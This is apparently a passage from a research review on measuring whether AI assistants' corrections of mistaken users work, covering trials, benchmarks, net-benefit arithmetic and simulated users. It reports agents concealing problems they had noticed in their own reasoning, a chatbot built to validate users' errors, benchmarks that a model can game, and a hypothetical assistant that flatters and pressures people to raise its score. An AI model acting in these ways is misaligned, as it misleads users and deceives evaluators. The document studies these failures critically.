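In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared warnings with verification tools. They told 477 people that they were trying out a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It came with a small warning icon, a verification button that people had to click, an optional verification button, or neither a warning nor a button.

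People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. A friendly manner may make corrections more pleasant to receive, but it can also make false ones easier to believe.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a warning icon alone didn't make people more skeptical. Only those who clicked a button to check the information trusted it less. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, and some of them were probably suspicious already, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether checking makes people more accurate or just more doubtful of everything.

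Stronger evidence supports giving people feedback on the correct answers, but this is hard to do outside an experiment. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, but someone who takes advice about a diet or a career may wait years to see the result and still not know whether the advice caused it.

People don't treat an AI's "unsure" as neutral. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them. In both experiments by He and colleagues, a verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines. It also lowered trust in true headlines in the first experiment, but slightly raised it in the second. An assistant that can't settle a question should probably explain what information is missing, though neither study tested whether this helps.

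People could also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyzed data from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. Independence matters because advice can make people less willing to admit they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

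Arguing back sometimes exposes an AI's mistake. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. An adviser that gave in had therefore almost always been defending a false answer. But most advisers defending a false answer never gave in, and GPT-5 didn't give in once in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions on which advisers had conceded most often.

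## Measuring whether a correction worked

Most tests of how AI models handle mistaken users check whether the model objects, not whether the user notices the objection, believes it or fixes the mistake. A model can therefore score well without helping the user.

### What current tests score

BullshitBench v2 consists of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. According to Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, three AI judges grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations. Because every question is nonsense, a model that rejected every question it received would get a perfect score.

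The standard for what counts as an objection can be low. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) passes a model if its output contains at least one valid critique of the flawed premise, even if that critique is a single sentence in the middle of a long reply.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) also scores what the model does after it notices a problem. Its 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations include one for a large-print book from a catalog that doesn't list font sizes. AI judges score only the model's reply, based on whether it notices the fault, identifies the cause and handles it sensibly. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most faults (60%) but came seventh of 11 on the combined score, with the top seven close together.

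*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an outcome. It adds plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from six existing benchmarks, then checks whether AI agents still complete the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. But in the coding tasks, automatic tests check the finished program, so an agent can pass by silently ignoring the user's suggestion, and the user may make the same suggestion again.

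In XYEval's customer service tasks, an AI plays the customer and is told to accept the agent's guidance if the agent pushes back. The benchmark therefore assumes that corrections work. When the simulated customer instead insisted on an explanation, the agents usually did slightly worse. Three Gemini models also failed to tell the customer about a problem in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had identified it in their reasoning.

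### Objections that readers miss

Even when a reply contains an objection, the reader may not take it in. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this on 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. They read AI replies to a student who wanted study resources about a false statement, and rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading.

Some replies objected to a false statement only indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification. After reading these replies, English and German speakers labeled the statement inaccurate in only 29% of their ratings. When the reply explicitly said the statement was wrong, this rose to 47% among English speakers and 44% among German speakers. A benchmark that checks only whether a reply contains an objection could pass both kinds of reply.

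Length may be part of the problem. Models' replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three of them.

The study is weaker evidence about which wording works best. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 25 people read each kind of reply in each language. The results also differed by language. Chinese speakers showed a significant change only after replies that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly.

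### Counting users instead of objections

An assistant's net benefit is the number of errors users fix beyond those they would have fixed anyway, minus the number of errors it causes by convincing users who were right to change their minds.

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and 300 of them are wrong about something. Without any correction, 30 of those 300 (10%) would notice and fix their mistake. The table compares two hypothetical assistants, assuming that wrong users who get no objection still fix their mistakes at the 10% rate.

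| Step | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong users who get an objection | 270 | 210 |
| Pushback rate | 270 / 300 = 90% | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| Errors fixed after an objection | 30% of 270 = 81 | 70% of 210 = 147 |
| Errors fixed without an objection | 10% of 30 = 3 | 10% of 90 = 9 |
| All errors fixed | 81 + 3 = 84 | 147 + 9 = 156 |
| Errors fixed beyond the 30 fixed anyway | 84 − 30 = 54 | 156 − 30 = 126 |
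| Correct users who get a mistaken correction | 70 of 700 | 40 of 700 |
| Correct users talked into an error | 21 | 28 |
| **Net benefit** | **54 − 21 = 33** | **126 − 28 = 98** |

A has a higher pushback rate than B, 90% to 70%, but B has about three times the net benefit. B wrongly corrects fewer of the users who were already right, but it misleads more of them because people are more likely to believe it.

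Researchers can measure net benefit without classifying any objections. With no corrections, 730 of the 1,000 users would end up right (the 700 who were right already and the 30 who recovered). With A, 763 end up right, and with B, 828. Subtracting 730 from each gives the same net benefits as before, 33 and 98. A trial could randomly assign people to an assistant that makes corrections or one that doesn't, and compare how many end up right.

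The comparison assistant must neither correct the mistake nor endorse it. If it praised the mistake, fewer than 10% of users might recover on their own, which would make the corrections look more useful than they are.

Net benefit also depends on how often users are wrong, so the same assistant could help beginners but harm experts. A corrects an extra 18% of users who are wrong (54 of 300) and misleads 3% of those who are right (21 of 700). It therefore does more harm than good when fewer than about 14% of users are wrong. For B, the threshold is about 9%.

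The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If talking a correct user into an error did three times as much harm as leaving an existing error in place, A's score would be −9 (54 − 63) and B's would be 42 (126 − 84).

A trial of this kind has to be large. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in the share who end up right would be almost 4 percentage points. The trial would easily detect B's benefit of 9.8 points but could miss A's 3.3. The trial also has to take every measurement from the same people. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy, ratings and outcomes in separate tests, so their results can't be used to calculate a net benefit.

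### Belief, confidence and durability

Asking people to rate a belief before and after a correction is inexpensive and detects small changes, but participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. *Pushback in a Haystack* reduced this problem by presenting the task as a rating of search suggestions and adding unrelated questions.

A yes-or-no question about belief misses changes in confidence. Suppose the user with two shops was 90% sure that the overall rate is 20%, and is only 60% sure after the correction. They would still say yes if asked whether the rate is 20%, but they might now check the figure before putting it on a slide.

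Researchers can score a correction by squaring the confidence a person places in the false claim before and after it. The score runs from 0 for no confidence to 1 for full confidence, and a drop in confidence from 90% to 60% lowers it from 0.81 to 0.36. Squaring penalizes confident errors most. If researchers pay people according to this score, people do best by reporting their true confidence. But many people aren't used to putting numbers on their confidence, so their answers can be inconsistent.

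To measure whether a correction lasts, researchers have to survey participants again later, as Costello and colleagues did in their 2024 trial. The follow-up costs more, and dropout can bias the result.

Asking the same question again also can't show whether someone has learned the method or just remembers the answer. A month later, researchers could give the user with two shops the results of two email campaigns sent to lists of different sizes. If the user averages the two response rates, they remembered 25% without learning why it was right.

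### Studies that measured action

What people do is usually the outcome that matters most, but it's expensive to observe and has many causes besides the correction.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured both students' beliefs and their work. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction models, each with four planted errors. Each student used a corrective chatbot for one task and an agreeable one, instructed to validate mistaken ideas, for the other. The students wrote down their theories about the errors before they started, and had 10 to 15 minutes per task.

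Students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty model's score and a fully repaired model's score with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but they spent more of their time following bad advice with the agreeable one. After it confirmed one student's mistaken theory, the student spent several exchanges fixing code unrelated to the real problem.

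The results for students' beliefs were less clear-cut than those for their work. Students rated 12 statements about each task from −100 (confident it was false) to 100 (confident it was true). The corrective chatbot made them significantly more confident in the right direction than the agreeable one did, mainly by improving beliefs that had been wrong. But the number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so a count of correct beliefs would have missed a difference that was clear in the students' work.

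Satisfaction ratings wouldn't have shown most of it either. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference in how agreeable they were. Correction also didn't always work. When the corrective chatbot told one student that their model was overfitting (fitting quirks of its training data), the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

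The study was small, and results varied widely between students. It compared a chatbot that corrected students with one that actively agreed with them, and no group worked without a chatbot. The gap between 49% and 5% therefore includes any harm done by the agreeing chatbot as well as the good done by the correcting one, so it doesn't measure the net benefit of correction.

Health researchers have recorded behavior on a larger scale. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls at middle schools in China. Parents in half of the school classes, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4 for two weeks. It answered questions and addressed rumors about the vaccine.

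By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Parents in the chatbot group were also better at recognizing rumors, by about 0.3 points on a four-point test. But their willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine didn't change significantly more than in the control group. Researchers who had asked only about willingness would have found no significant benefit from the chatbot.

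Most of the effect was in appointments that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group. About 19% of parents in each group dropped out or couldn't be matched to their earlier answers. The chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, which may have prompted some bookings on its own. And the chatbot gave information about prices and appointments, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from correcting false beliefs.

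These results suggest that belief is an unreliable stand-in for action, and a much larger study of political persuasion supports this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

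The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible, but the second experiment also found no significant correlation. The AI was asking people to support a cause, and the link between attitudes and actions may be closer when a correction only requires someone to change a number on a slide.

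Other evidence suggests that some findings about attitudes do carry over to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI outperformed professional canvassers not only at changing attitudes but also at raising real donations.

### Simulated users

Simulating users with AI is much cheaper than recruiting people, but simulated users are often too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 AI simulators on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or vagueness, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

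*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. An assistant tuned on simulated users might therefore correct some groups badly without its developer noticing.

Simulated opinions also change differently from real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 British participants read Reddit comments on topics such as universal basic income and rate their opinions before and after. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's initial opinion, demographics and personality. The simulated opinions changed more often than the participants' did, but usually by less. The models also failed to predict which comments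 people would find convincing, which is what a developer comparing two wordings of a correction needs to know.

People's reactions to being contradicted are hard to simulate. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, the simulator Luna argued back as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed, which real users did not do. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also simulating users, did argue more when challenged, but it argued back after 50% of challenges, while real users in the same conversations did so after 21%. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of arguing back closer to that of real users but didn't make it more responsive to disagreement.

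Simulated users can still help developers find conversations in which an assistant fails to object. But the 30% and 70% in the example of A and B have to be measured with real people, because a developer who scripts a simulated user to accept corrections determines the result in advance.

### Does scoring belief change reward manipulation?

If developers score an assistant by how many people it persuades, they may end up with one that flatters, pressures or misleads. Scoring it by net benefit only partly prevents this. If the developer of B trains it to use flattery and pressure, so that 90% of people give in whether its objection is right or wrong, B fixes 168 errors beyond the 30 that would be fixed anyway (189 + 9 − 30) and talks 36 correct users into an error. Its net benefit rises from 98 to 132, even though it has become more manipulative.

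Developers who reward an assistant only when people follow through might make the problem worse by training it to explain less and push more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Asking for gradually larger commitments raised signatures by 20.6 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

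One remedy is to report separately how often people accept correct objections and how often they accept mistaken ones. For B, both rates are 70%, so its users can't tell its correct objections from its mistaken ones. If showing its calculations cut acceptance of B's mistaken objections to 30%, only 12 users who were right would be misled, and its net benefit would rise to 114 without any manipulation. People can sometimes resist an AI's false advice, especially on subjects they know well, so a reduction like this is a realistic goal.

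Developers should also require truthful arguments for an assistant to pass, so that it can't make up for false claims by persuading more people. This needn't make the assistant much less persuasive, since GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories about as well when told to be accurate. Costello and colleagues found that when it promoted a theory, 5.9% of its checkable claims were clearly false with the instruction, compared with 22.8% in a separate study without it. When it debunked a theory, the figures were 4.0% with the instruction and 4.5% without. An AI did the fact-checking. Reviewers should also ask what the assistant left out.

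The measure also has to allow for informed disagreement. In Hou and colleagues' trial, parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version they preferred was in short supply and cost $183 a dose. A parent might have given up a false belief about side effects and still decided not to buy it. Counting that as a failed correction would reward a chatbot for pressuring people to buy a vaccine they can't afford.

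Researchers can separate these cases by asking people who didn't act on the correction whether they saw it, whether they believe it and why they kept their original plan. Some will make up a reason afterward, so it helps to ask about their goals before giving the correction. For the user with two shops, that earlier answer would show whether keeping 20% was a sensible choice or an uncorrected error.
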